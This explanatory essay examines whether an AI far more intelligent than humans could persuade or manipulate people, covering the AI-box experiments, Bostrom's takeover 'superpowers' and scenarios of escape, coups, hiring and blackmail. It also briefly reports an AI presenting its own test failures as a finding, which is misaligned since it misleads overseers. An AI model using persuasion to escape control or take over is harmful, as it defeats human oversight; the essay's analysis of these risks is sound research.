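# The gap between human and superhuman intelligence in arguments about AI persuasion and manipulation

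## Persuasion, manipulation and the argument from a large gap

Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine far more intelligent than any human could talk people into almost anything. They infer a difference in power over people from a difference in intelligence. Much of their warning depends on that inference, because a computer program can change the physical world only through machines connected to it or through people, whom it must persuade, trick, threaten or pay. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, counts persuasive AI among the classic risk scenarios, as a danger to elections and, in the more dramatic versions, to human control over AI.

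The argument was made before there were machines to test it on. One well-known early statement dates from 2002, when no program could hold a serious conversation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, changed that, and by 2026 researchers had compared how often AI systems and professional human persuaders changed people's minds. Much of the dispute is about how far such results apply to a machine much more intelligent than today's.

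### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

Persuading someone means changing what they believe, want or do by communicating with them. If a friend shows you a train timetable and you decide to take the train instead of driving, the friend has persuaded you. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or misleads the person's judgement, for instance by deceit or by playing on an emotion. A letting agent who invents a rival applicant to get you to sign the lease this afternoon is manipulating you.

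Coercion works by force or threat. A mugger can get a wallet without changing the victim's opinion of mugging. In a trade, one side offers something the other side wants. If you pay a neighbour's son to mow the lawn, he doesn't have to care about the lawn. A rough test for telling persuasion from these two is whether the words would still work if the speaker had nothing to give and nothing to threaten with. Some cases fall in between, such as a promised cure for cancer, which is an offer but works only if the listener believes in the cure.

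Authors define persuasion and manipulation differently, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count as AI persuasion any process in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs. They do not require intent, because it is hard to say whether a program intends anything. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

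Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much wider definition in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026). It covers a loose family of abilities, including lying, emotional pressure, the use of true facts selected to mislead, appeals to a person's identity or attention, and messages to whole populations. It also includes changing what people expect of one another. For example, a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup may join it, which helps make the belief true. Linch excludes only "unskilled" coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, and unskilled payment.

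These choices can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. One contributor to *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, counts bribery and blackmail as the most effective kinds of persuasion. It therefore seems "trivial" to them that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion, since it could dig out everybody's secrets and desires. Perhaps it could, but that would demonstrate the power of surveillance and leverage. How far communication can move people without bribes or threats would still be an open question.

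### Superhuman by which yardstick

To call a system superhuman at persuasion is to compare it with some human, and a good deal depends on which one. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four rough tiers:

- the median person;
- the median professional at his or her own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation;
- the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political conversation;
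- persuaders meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

Whether a machine's persuasion counts as superhuman depends on which tier of human persuader it is compared with, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose several persuaders each spend ten minutes chatting with people who dislike a proposed tax. People who talk to nobody rate their agreement with the tax at 30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 32 after a chat with an ordinary volunteer, 35 after a professional canvasser, 39 after the best debater anyone can find, and 37 after the machine. The machine's effect is 7 points, against 2 for the volunteer, 5 for the professional and 9 for the debater. A headline writer could fairly call the machine superhuman compared with the volunteer or the professional, but compared with the debater it is only very good. The comparison with the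 debater is the one that matters to the argument about intelligence, in which superhuman persuasion means persuasion clearly better than that of the best humans.

Any comparison between AI and human persuaders depends on the task as much as on which humans are chosen. Winning a ten-minute text chat and holding a political coalition together for ten years are both persuasion, and a system could excel at the first while being hopeless at the second. Linch sees roughly this split in the AI systems of 2026. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an essay from October, placed them between the median person and the median professional across all kinds of persuasion. The December essay rated the same systems between professionals and the best humans in laboratory settings, but between the median person and professionals in the world at large. The laboratory rating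 rests mostly on attitude change within a single text conversation, where AI has beaten expert persuaders. The real-world rating also covers long relationships, movement-building and talking employees into giving away access.

Tadepalli looks at much the same experiments and calls frontier AI "superhuman at persuasion" on paper, but finds no comparable effect outside the experiments. He and Linch disagree less about the facts than it may seem, because they use "superhuman" differently. Linch reserves it for systems more persuasive than Clinton and Zhou, while Tadepalli applies it to systems that out-argued the champion debaters and canvassers in a study.

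Superhuman intelligence can also be measured against individuals or against humanity as a whole. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports that experts use "artificial superintelligence" for an AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even for one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom chose a collective standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, he listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these powers only if it substantially exceeds the rest of global civilization combined in that area. By that measure, an AI that campaigned better than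 any living politician would not have the social manipulation superpower unless it could also outdo all the world's parties, churches, advertisers and diplomats together.

### From one gap to the other

The capability gap is easily confused with the influence gap. The capability gap is how far an AI exceeds humans in general problem-solving ability. The influence gap is how much more an AI can change people's beliefs or actions than the best human persuaders can. Among humans, people who are very good at solving problems are often not as good at persuading others. For example, the cleverest mathematician in a town may well lose an election for its council.

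The influence gap may also look different depending on whether one measures changes in opinions or in attitudes. Burtell and Woodside take this distinction from psychology, where opinions are the answers a person usually gives to a question and attitudes are the inclination to approach or avoid something. They expect the more dangerous effects to come through attitudes, which are more closely tied to behavior. A machine might change people's answers on a questionnaire a lot while barely changing what they do.

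The argument from a large gap infers a gap in influence from a gap in capability. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this inference explicitly in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He sees no reason to expect AIs to resemble the nerdy humans people imagine, brilliant with technology and clueless with people. Persuasion differs from proving theorems, he argues, but it is still a skill, and an intellect as far above ours as ours is above a lion's might be able to equal or outdo the most charming human sociopaths. He cites Hitler, who used oratory and a feel for people's prejudices to take over a continent, and asks why a superintelligence should do worse.

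The comparison with lions shows that a large lead in intelligence can bring power. But people dominate lions with rifles, fences and zoos, not persuasion, so the comparison doesn't show whether such a lead makes communication with the weaker mind more effective or only makes it unnecessary.

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. The gap premise: AI will far exceed human general intelligence.
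2. The transfer premise: greater general intelligence brings greater influence over people.
3. The headroom premise: people can be moved much further than the best human persuaders have moved them.
4. The access premise: the AI will have the contact, time, attention and trust it needs to persuade.
5. The sufficiency premise: the influence gained is enough to bring about the feared outcome.

Conclusion: an AI could bring about the feared outcome by persuading people.

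Writers rarely separate these steps. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, instead uses the single premise that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, humans included, under its control. Persuasion is only one of those means. Splitting the premise up lets people accept one part and doubt another, as most people in this debate do.

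In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The elephant has the larger brain but no such mastery over the mouse. Bostrom also describes an indirect route from intelligence to influence. AI systems may have very uneven skills, but one that is strong at AI research could use that strength to build the social skills it lacks.

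The effect of a capability gap also depends on headroom, meaning how much more influence greater skill could gain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the general point with board games. A person can learn every possible line of tic-tac-toe, and after that even a vastly superior opponent cannot surprise them. Chess and Go have far more possible lines, so a better player can surprise a good one. If human minds are like tic-tac-toe in this respect, so that the best demagogues and salespeople already get nearly everything that talk can get, then a large capability gap produces only a small gap in influence, even if capability transfers completely to persuasion.

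The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that people change important actions after a short exchange with someone they do not trust, which is that creatures so easily led would have fared badly. It also argues that persuasion today is limited mainly by how much time a persuader can spend on each person. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than any advertisement does, and an AI could spend as much time as they do with very many people.

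How much influence an AI would need depends on the outcome one fears. An AI might need to get only one employee to do one forbidden thing to escape a locked computer. To swing a close election, it would need to influence many people slightly. To bring about a coup, it would need to get a few dozen officers to risk their lives at the same time. An effect of a few percentage points might decide the election but be useless for the escape or the coup.

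The conclusion requires all five premises, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If someone gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide, because most of the premises are matters of degree and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a persuader with little headroom but enormous access may achieve as much as one with enormous headroom but little access. Even if the argument fails, advanced AI could still be dangerous, because hacking and inventing weapons don't depend on persuading anyone.

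### The strong version and the moderate one

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. The strong version is that a text conversation can make almost anyone do almost anything. The moderate version is that an AI becomes clearly better than the best human persuaders, which does not require anyone to be helpless against it.

The strong version goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In July 2002, in the mailing-list post *AI-Box Experiments*, he responded to a common proposal for keeping AI safe by sealing it in hardware with a single channel to its programmers, who would let it out only once they were convinced it was harmless. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers are the weak point. A mind that thinks both faster and better than a human, he wrote, can probably "take over a human mind through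 a text-only terminal". He offered to play the AI against doubters in what became known as the AI-box games. On his page of suggested rules, he called the claim "very strong". That description is fair because, even with the "probably", the claim applies to people who have firmly resolved beforehand to say no.

Alexander suggested that a superintelligence might go beyond conversation and find a pattern of buzzes and hums that stops conscious thought and leaves the hearer ready to obey. He admitted that this sounded silly to him, but added that nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. The same comparison could be used to defend any imagined power, so it is hard to refute but gives no reason to expect this one.

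Linch argues for the moderate version and says explicitly that it doesn't require hypnosis or "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack thought as a hacker hijacks a program. Linch's examples are an AI substantially better than Clinton at politics, than Zhou at diplomacy, or than Muhammad at leading a religious movement. All three people changed history even though none of them could convert everyone they met.

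The strong and moderate versions depend on different premises. The strong version relies almost entirely on transfer and headroom and hardly at all on access, since it holds that one listener, one line of text and a few hours are enough. The moderate version needs only modest headroom, but it also requires the AI to have time and a large or well-placed audience willing to listen. Evidence therefore seldom bears on both versions equally. An experiment in which AI beats canvassers by a few points supports the moderate version but provides almost no evidence about whether an AI could persuade a determined guard at a terminal. Proof that no string of words can overpower a resolute person would count against the strong version without refuting the moderate one.

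Yudkowsky's later case does not rest on the strong version. In their September 2025 book, he and Nate Soares ask whether an entity that deeply understood human brains could hack them, and answer, "Maybe, maybe not." They take the possibility seriously because memory and reasoning are far less well understood than vision. Vision scientists can now design optical illusions that nobody could have made fifty years ago, because they have learned how the visual cortex processes visual input. A superintelligence that understood memory and reasoning might produce "memory illusions", which could reliably make a man remember his boss giving an order that the boss never gave, or illusions that reliably cause an error of reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares then set this possibility aside and argue that humanity would lose even without it, though they call it fantasy to suppose that an attack could come only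 in ways that humans understand.

In that more cautious version, the AI gets people to act for it mainly by hiring them. The two authors describe @Truth_Terminal, an account on the social network X that someone had connected to a language model. It began asking for money to rent its own server, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Hiring people is trade, whereas the appeal that brought in the first money comes closer to persuasion. But that appeal took no more skill than any street fundraiser has, and their remark that Andreessen "liked it enough" suggests he was amused rather than overpowered.

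### Superhuman persuasion without a large gap

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had a similar worry for a different reason. In October 2023 he wrote on social media that he expected AI to outdo humans at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Lee's Fox News article, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023), reported the remark as a warning about what AI might become.

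Altman's forecast depends on neither a large capability gap nor the transfer premise, since a system can be extraordinary at one thing and unremarkable at most others, as chess programs were for decades. A language model might learn from millions of conversations which replies win people over without getting any better at physics. The forecast still depends on the other three premises: that people can be moved further than the best human persuaders have moved them, that they will listen, and that the effect will be large enough to matter. By October 2025 his emphasis had shifted. The summary of his interview in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) describes him as more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover. That worry fits Burtell and Woodside's definition, which does not require intent.

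A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* guesses the reverse order, with superhuman mathematics and programming coming long before superhuman persuasion. Persuading others has long affected how many descendants people leave, so evolution has had time to hone the skill, but it never selected for proving theorems. Machines would therefore face much stronger human competition in persuasion. The commenter has doubts about this guess, because language models already argue rather well. Elon Musk, in a post of October 2026 that Tadepalli reproduces, expected many people, possibly himself included, to get "one-shotted" (beaten with a single blow) by "super persuasive super intelligences". His prediction again assumes a large gap, since the persuaders are superintelligences.

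Linch has also become less confident in the order Altman predicted. After reports in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that developers would build or deploy superhuman persuaders before AI research was fully automated. If automation comes first, the earliest superhuman persuader may already be far more capable than humans in other ways, and the size of the capability gap would matter again.

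## How far above humans a machine could be

The gap premise, that AI will far exceed human general intelligence, contains two claims. The first is that machines will surpass the best humans, and the second is that they will surpass them by a wide margin. By the end of 2026, the first was much easier to defend than the second. The strong version of the argument depends on both, because a guard who could resist the cleverest person alive might also resist someone slightly cleverer.

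Some routes to disaster would require only a small gap between human and machine intelligence. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts sets out the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, then lists its weaknesses. She counts an AI as superhuman if it is somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In her outline, a rapid catastrophe could come from exceptional intelligence, but also from destructive ideas that a mind only slightly beyond ours could find. The slower route, in which AI systems gradually gather power and resources, relies on their being far more intelligent than people.

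### The line from mouse to Einstein

The best-known picture of a large gap is a horizontal line that Yudkowsky used to draw in his lectures and described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He writes that in everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On his line, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two close together, and the line continues to the right. He puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because they have the same brain parts, with perhaps a few small genetic differences, and he thinks the step from a chimpanzee's brain to either of theirs is far larger.

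If the human range is that narrow, a steadily improving AI would pass through it quickly, and there is no obvious reason it would stop just beyond Einstein. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that do not apply to a data centre. Yudkowsky adds that brains are badly suited to research, since people need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. A scientist who had one important insight every five waking minutes would have 5,760 a month, far more than anyone has.

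At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural difference. He had read about Jupiter Brains, imaginary planet-sized computers, at the age of twelve, though he concedes that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. But Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs, while Hofstadter may have been thinking of what the brains achieve.

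Those units can give very different distances. A commenter on the original post at the blog Overcoming Bias thought Yudkowsky had understated his point, since mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, which makes even the distance from mouse to Einstein tiny. The similarity is a good reason to think that many stranger and better designs are possible. But it also shows that anatomy is a poor measure of ability, because it places a mouse close to Einstein and leaves out most of the differences people care about.

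The comparison of species shows that fairly modest changes to a brain can have enormous consequences, and it gives no reason to think that humans are near the top. It cannot show how far up the top is, because the scale has no units. It also fits the difference in persuasive skill between a tongue-tied volunteer and Bill Clinton, which is about as large as anyone has seen, into the small space between the village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky remarks that humans evolved to hunt deer and then to argue for a bigger share of the meat, and he guesses that the arguing takes most of the brainpower. If he is right, there may be a great deal of room above Einstein in physics but much less above a gifted talker in argument.

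Better brains also explain only part of the human lead over chimpanzees that the diagram attributes to them. In an essay on AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) point out that modern humans differ very little in biology from their distant ancestors. Modern humans can change the planet's climate because they have inherited knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI trained on human writing inherits much of that knowledge too, so it would not have to start where the first humans did.

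### Speed and copying

The speed of electronics is a more concrete reason to expect a large gap. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the transistors in an ordinary processor switch billions of times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while signals in a wire move at a large fraction of the speed of light. These figures don't translate directly into speed of thought, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, and a computer may need a huge number of steps to match them. Still, language models can already write dozens of words a second, while a person speaks two or three.

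Suppose that a future system thinks 100 times faster than a person but no better. A two-hour conversation gives it the equivalent of 200 hours to think, or five working weeks. If the other person takes 30 seconds to type a message, the system has the equivalent of 50 minutes to prepare. It could draft twenty replies to the message it expects, predict how the person would take each one, and send the best, which no human could do in 30 seconds.

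None of this shows that the system would get its way. The conversation still runs at the listener's speed. Someone who talks for half of the two hours at 150 words a minute says about 9,000 words, and the system has only those to go on, however long it analyzes them. It also can't give the listener a week to absorb an idea before returning to it. Nor does more time supply a better kind of thinking. A songwriter with no ear for melody may still write a bad song after five weeks. A barrister may spend weeks preparing for a two-hour cross-examination, yet hostile witnesses seldom break down and confess. That suggests the returns to preparation diminish, although the fast system could do the equivalent of weeks of fresh thinking after each answer, which the barrister can't.

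Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that speed matters much in most areas. They accept that it explains why machines are so much better than people at chess. But they argue that few real tasks require long, fast calculations or very quick reactions, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. Conversation requires quick reactions too, but ordinary people manage those well enough, so a machine's advantage there would have to come from what it does with the extra time its speed gives it.

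Another advantage of AI systems is that they can be copied. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a human negotiator, whose skill is lost when they die. Once a developer has trained one AI system, it can run as many copies as it has computers for and use what happens to one copy to train all the others. A chatbot company could collect in a minute the few thousand conversations that a busy canvasser might learn from in a year.

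A thousand copies of a mediocre negotiator are all still mediocre, and they have the same blind spots. Copying an AI lets it talk to more people, which supports the access premise more than the gap premise. Copying widens the capability gap only if the copies can divide up a problem or if their pooled experience makes each of them better.

Pooled experience helps only when the system can find out what worked. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within a few hours could beat any human. The cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Some persuasion is closer to chess. A chat about a proposed tax is easy to repeat, and the listener can state an opinion at the end. But a system trying to persuade generals to start a coup couldn't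 practice on millions of them first.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption behind all of these arguments, that it makes sense to place minds above or below one another. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species and can't be measured along one dimension. They prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. People have gained power mainly through technology, and AI is more technology, so they think an AI should be compared with a person who is using AI. They see no useful sense in which the AI is the more intelligent of the two. They add that in many areas, including persuasion, people already perform close to the limit of what is possible.

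Narayanan and Kapoor compare the machine with a person using AI, so a persuasive machine would face people who have AI help of their own. A voter could ask an assistant to check a chatbot's claims, and a guard could show the whole conversation to a second AI before unlocking anything. An experiment on people without such help would then overstate the machine's advantage. But the person has to bother to consult the assistant, and the assistant has to be good enough and honest. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, the human in a mixed team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If persuasion ever became like that, the person would just be passing on a second AI's advice, which would not reassure anyone who worries that advanced AIs may share the same bad aims.

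A defender of the gap premise can also do without a single scale of intelligence. The argument requires only that AI get better results than people at most of the tasks that matter, such as engineering, planning, research and making money. Sports scientists have no agreed measure of athletic ability that ranks a swimmer against a weightlifter, yet an Olympic decathlete would beat nearly any office worker at nearly any sport. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with the pessimists about whether greater capability leads to uncontrolled power.

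If the defender gives up the single scale, a lead in one task no longer implies a lead in another unless someone shows that the two abilities go together. Rankings of AI systems against each other already have this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on the software tests. These figures don't show which of the two is the better persuader.

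### What a measured gap looks like

Chess shows what it takes to put a number on a gap in skill. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose, by more if the result is a surprise. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, 400 points gives about 0.91 and 800 points about 0.99. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, the highest any human has reached, while the best chess programs stand above 3600 on the lists that rank computers. The programs earn those ratings mostly against one another, so the comparison is rough. But a lead of 700 points would leave the human expecting fewer than two points from a hundred games.

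Chess ratings are meaningful because players agree on the rules, every game has a result, and there are enough games to average out luck. Persuasion as a whole has none of these features. A debating league could rate speakers by pairing them on opposite sides before an audience, but the ratings would depend on the topics and audiences and would cover only debating. Many of the acts of persuasion people fear most, such as recruiting officers for a coup, happen at most once.

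Unlike a chess player, who must move even when every move is bad, a guard who has run out of good arguments can also say no or leave the room. Extra skill might therefore make much less difference in persuasion than in chess, even if someone organised a long series of matches between persuaders and people trying to resist them. Nobody yet knows how to measure whether a machine is as far above us in persuasion as a chess program is above Carlsen.

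### The record at the end of 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can go beyond what people have managed comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproved since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the result (Michael Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he recalls that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish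 line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

This is strong evidence for the gap premise in mathematics, since generations of the most gifted people had tried and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it the achievement of a person using AI, though in Alpöge's own account the person falls behind. Proofs also suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check each step immediately.

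METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a broader measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on mainly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

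That growth makes it more likely that AI will soon surpass people at a wide range of work. It is weaker evidence of how far AI will surpass them, because it is measured in human working time. That unit works well for measuring how much of a skilled person's work an AI can take over, but poorly for measuring how much an AI can do that no person could.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how far the results depend on METR's estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic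 error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore firmer evidence than any single figure, since a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours, or 23.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecasters' horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

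Epoch AI got a similar impression when it tried to automate its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output on tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics by the standards they apply to employees. The two best systems in October averaged 65 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean that the AI could take over the task. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing such short outputs that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about those models.

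The next round, in November, covered newer systems. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Astra 6.2 averaged 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, so a general score poorly predicted performance on open-ended work, even among the leading models. These results are evidence against the idea that AI was already far above people in general, but much weaker evidence against the forecast that it will be, because the weak areas are improving too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new tests for AI, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

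How large the gap becomes may depend on whether AI can speed up its own development. Earlier in November METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could do such research itself, by asking leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

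Success at persuasion is easy to check in some cases and hard in others. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and is rewarded for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear. Developers can tell within an hour whether a stranger signed a petition after a ten-minute chat, but it may take years to find out whether an adviser has gained a minister's trust, and by then the minister may have lost office for some other reason. Developers could therefore train a machine to be far better than humans at getting signatures while it remained ordinary at gaining a minister's trust.

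## Whether greater intelligence brings greater influence

The transfer premise, that greater general intelligence brings greater influence over people, can fail even if the gap premise is true. A machine might prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859 and still sell no more cars than a good car salesman. Writers argued about this long before anyone could test it.

### Cats, emus and people

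In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb and published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked Bostrom's case with examples of clever humans who fail to control animals. In one, Stephen Hawking wants to get his cat into a carrier. He knows a lot about cats, and could even give up physics to study them, but he can't talk the cat into the carrier if it doesn't want to go. Cegłowski expected some listeners to think the example unfair because Hawking was disabled. He answered that an AI would also start without a body, on a server, and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people.

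Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, could pick the cat up, but he would be using strength rather than intelligence, and the cat would have a fair chance of winning. Numbers and weapons don't always help either. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were troubling farmers. The birds scattered, and in Cegłowski's comic account they won the war.

Cegłowski argues that a very large gap in intelligence might reduce the more intelligent mind's influence. He says that we can't think like a cat, and that there is no guarantee a mind far more intelligent than ours could think like a human.

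Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the talk in 2017. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that Einstein wouldn't need force if he had time to train the cat with rewards, and that an AI that wanted a cat in a carrier could hire someone over the internet to put it there. On the emus, it argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for example, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI's main answer is that people are far more social than cats and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, which makes them easier to persuade, hire or blackmail through a text channel.

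Most of these replies defend the claim that AI is dangerous rather than the transfer premise. Hiring is trade, blackmail is coercion, and poisoning rats doesn't involve persuasion. The point about ideas and reasons does concern persuasion, and it weakens Cegłowski's examples a good deal. Hawking and his cat differ in intelligence, but they also have no common language, so he can't promise it food later in return for obeying him now. His failure may be due to either difference.

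However, language gives the weaker side defences that cats and emus lack. People can warn one another that the man who says he is calling from the bank is a thief, so an argument that works on one person today may be widely known as a trick next month. They can also ask a friend for a second opinion, or agree never to open a certain door, whatever the person outside says.

A parent and a small child make a better comparison than a physicist and a cat, because the parent and child share a language despite a large gap in ability. Most adults can convince a four-year-old that a coin has vanished, but the same adults may spend twenty minutes failing to get the child to put on shoes. In this case, the adult's greater ability helps much more with changing what the child believes than with changing what the child agrees to do. The adults who are best at getting the child to cooperate are usually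 those who have spent a lot of time with small children, regardless of their talent for mathematics, just as good dog trainers have usually spent years with dogs.

If influencing another kind of mind depends on experience of that kind of mind, AI is better placed to influence people than Cegłowski supposed in 2016. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models start with a lot of information about how people think. That answers the worry about whether AI can think like a human better than an appeal to intelligence alone does, but it also means that the influence would come as much from the training material as from the size of the intelligence gap.

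MIRI also gives a reason to expect ability in one area to transfer to others. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, yet the human brain has no separate part for marine engineering. The abilities behind these achievements must have evolved to solve different problems. Among humans, those with more working memory do better at almost all mentally demanding tasks. If problem-solving ability is that general, some of it should carry over to persuasion, which involves guessing what someone wants, planning what to say and noticing when it isn't working. How much carries over is harder to say, because persuasion, unlike building submarines, is something all our ancestors had to do.

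### A skill that evolution has already improved

One guess is that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because evolution may already have made most of the possible improvements to the human brain's ability to persuade. Even the best mathematicians, by contrast, work with a brain that evolved for other things.

If the argument is right, a given gain in general intelligence will improve persuasive ability less than mathematical ability, but the argument gives no reason to think persuasive ability won't improve at all. Cegłowski's own talk contains a good counterexample. Evolution shaped cheetahs for speed, and someone who met one before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle is faster, although no series of small changes to a cheetah would produce one.

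Software can likewise have abilities that no orator could have evolved. MIRI mentions programs that measure a person's heart rate from slight colour changes in a video of their face. A persuader with that ability could tell which sentence made the listener's pulse jump. It might not know what to do next, since polygraph examiners have recorded pulses for about a century and still can't reliably tell who is lying.

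The evolutionary argument also applies better to some kinds of persuasion than to others. Our ancestors mostly dealt with people they knew, face to face, and had to live with the consequences. They didn't discuss public issues with strangers in writing. This suggests that machines will overtake people first in short text conversations on public issues, and much later in winning the trust of colleagues over several years. That fits Linch's ratings of 2026 systems, which were higher in laboratory settings than in the world at large.

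### Practice on real people

It is also unclear how a machine would learn to persuade. Language models learn about people mainly by reading what they have written. This teaches a model to predict what a person will say next, which is different from knowing how that person would respond to things the model might say. Similarly, someone who has only watched poker may predict the players' bets quite well but not know how they would react to his own bluff.

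To learn what influences people, an AI system has to try things on them. Each attempt takes up somebody's time, and a lasting change in behaviour may take a year to show. By contrast, a computer can check an attempted mathematical proof with almost no time or money.

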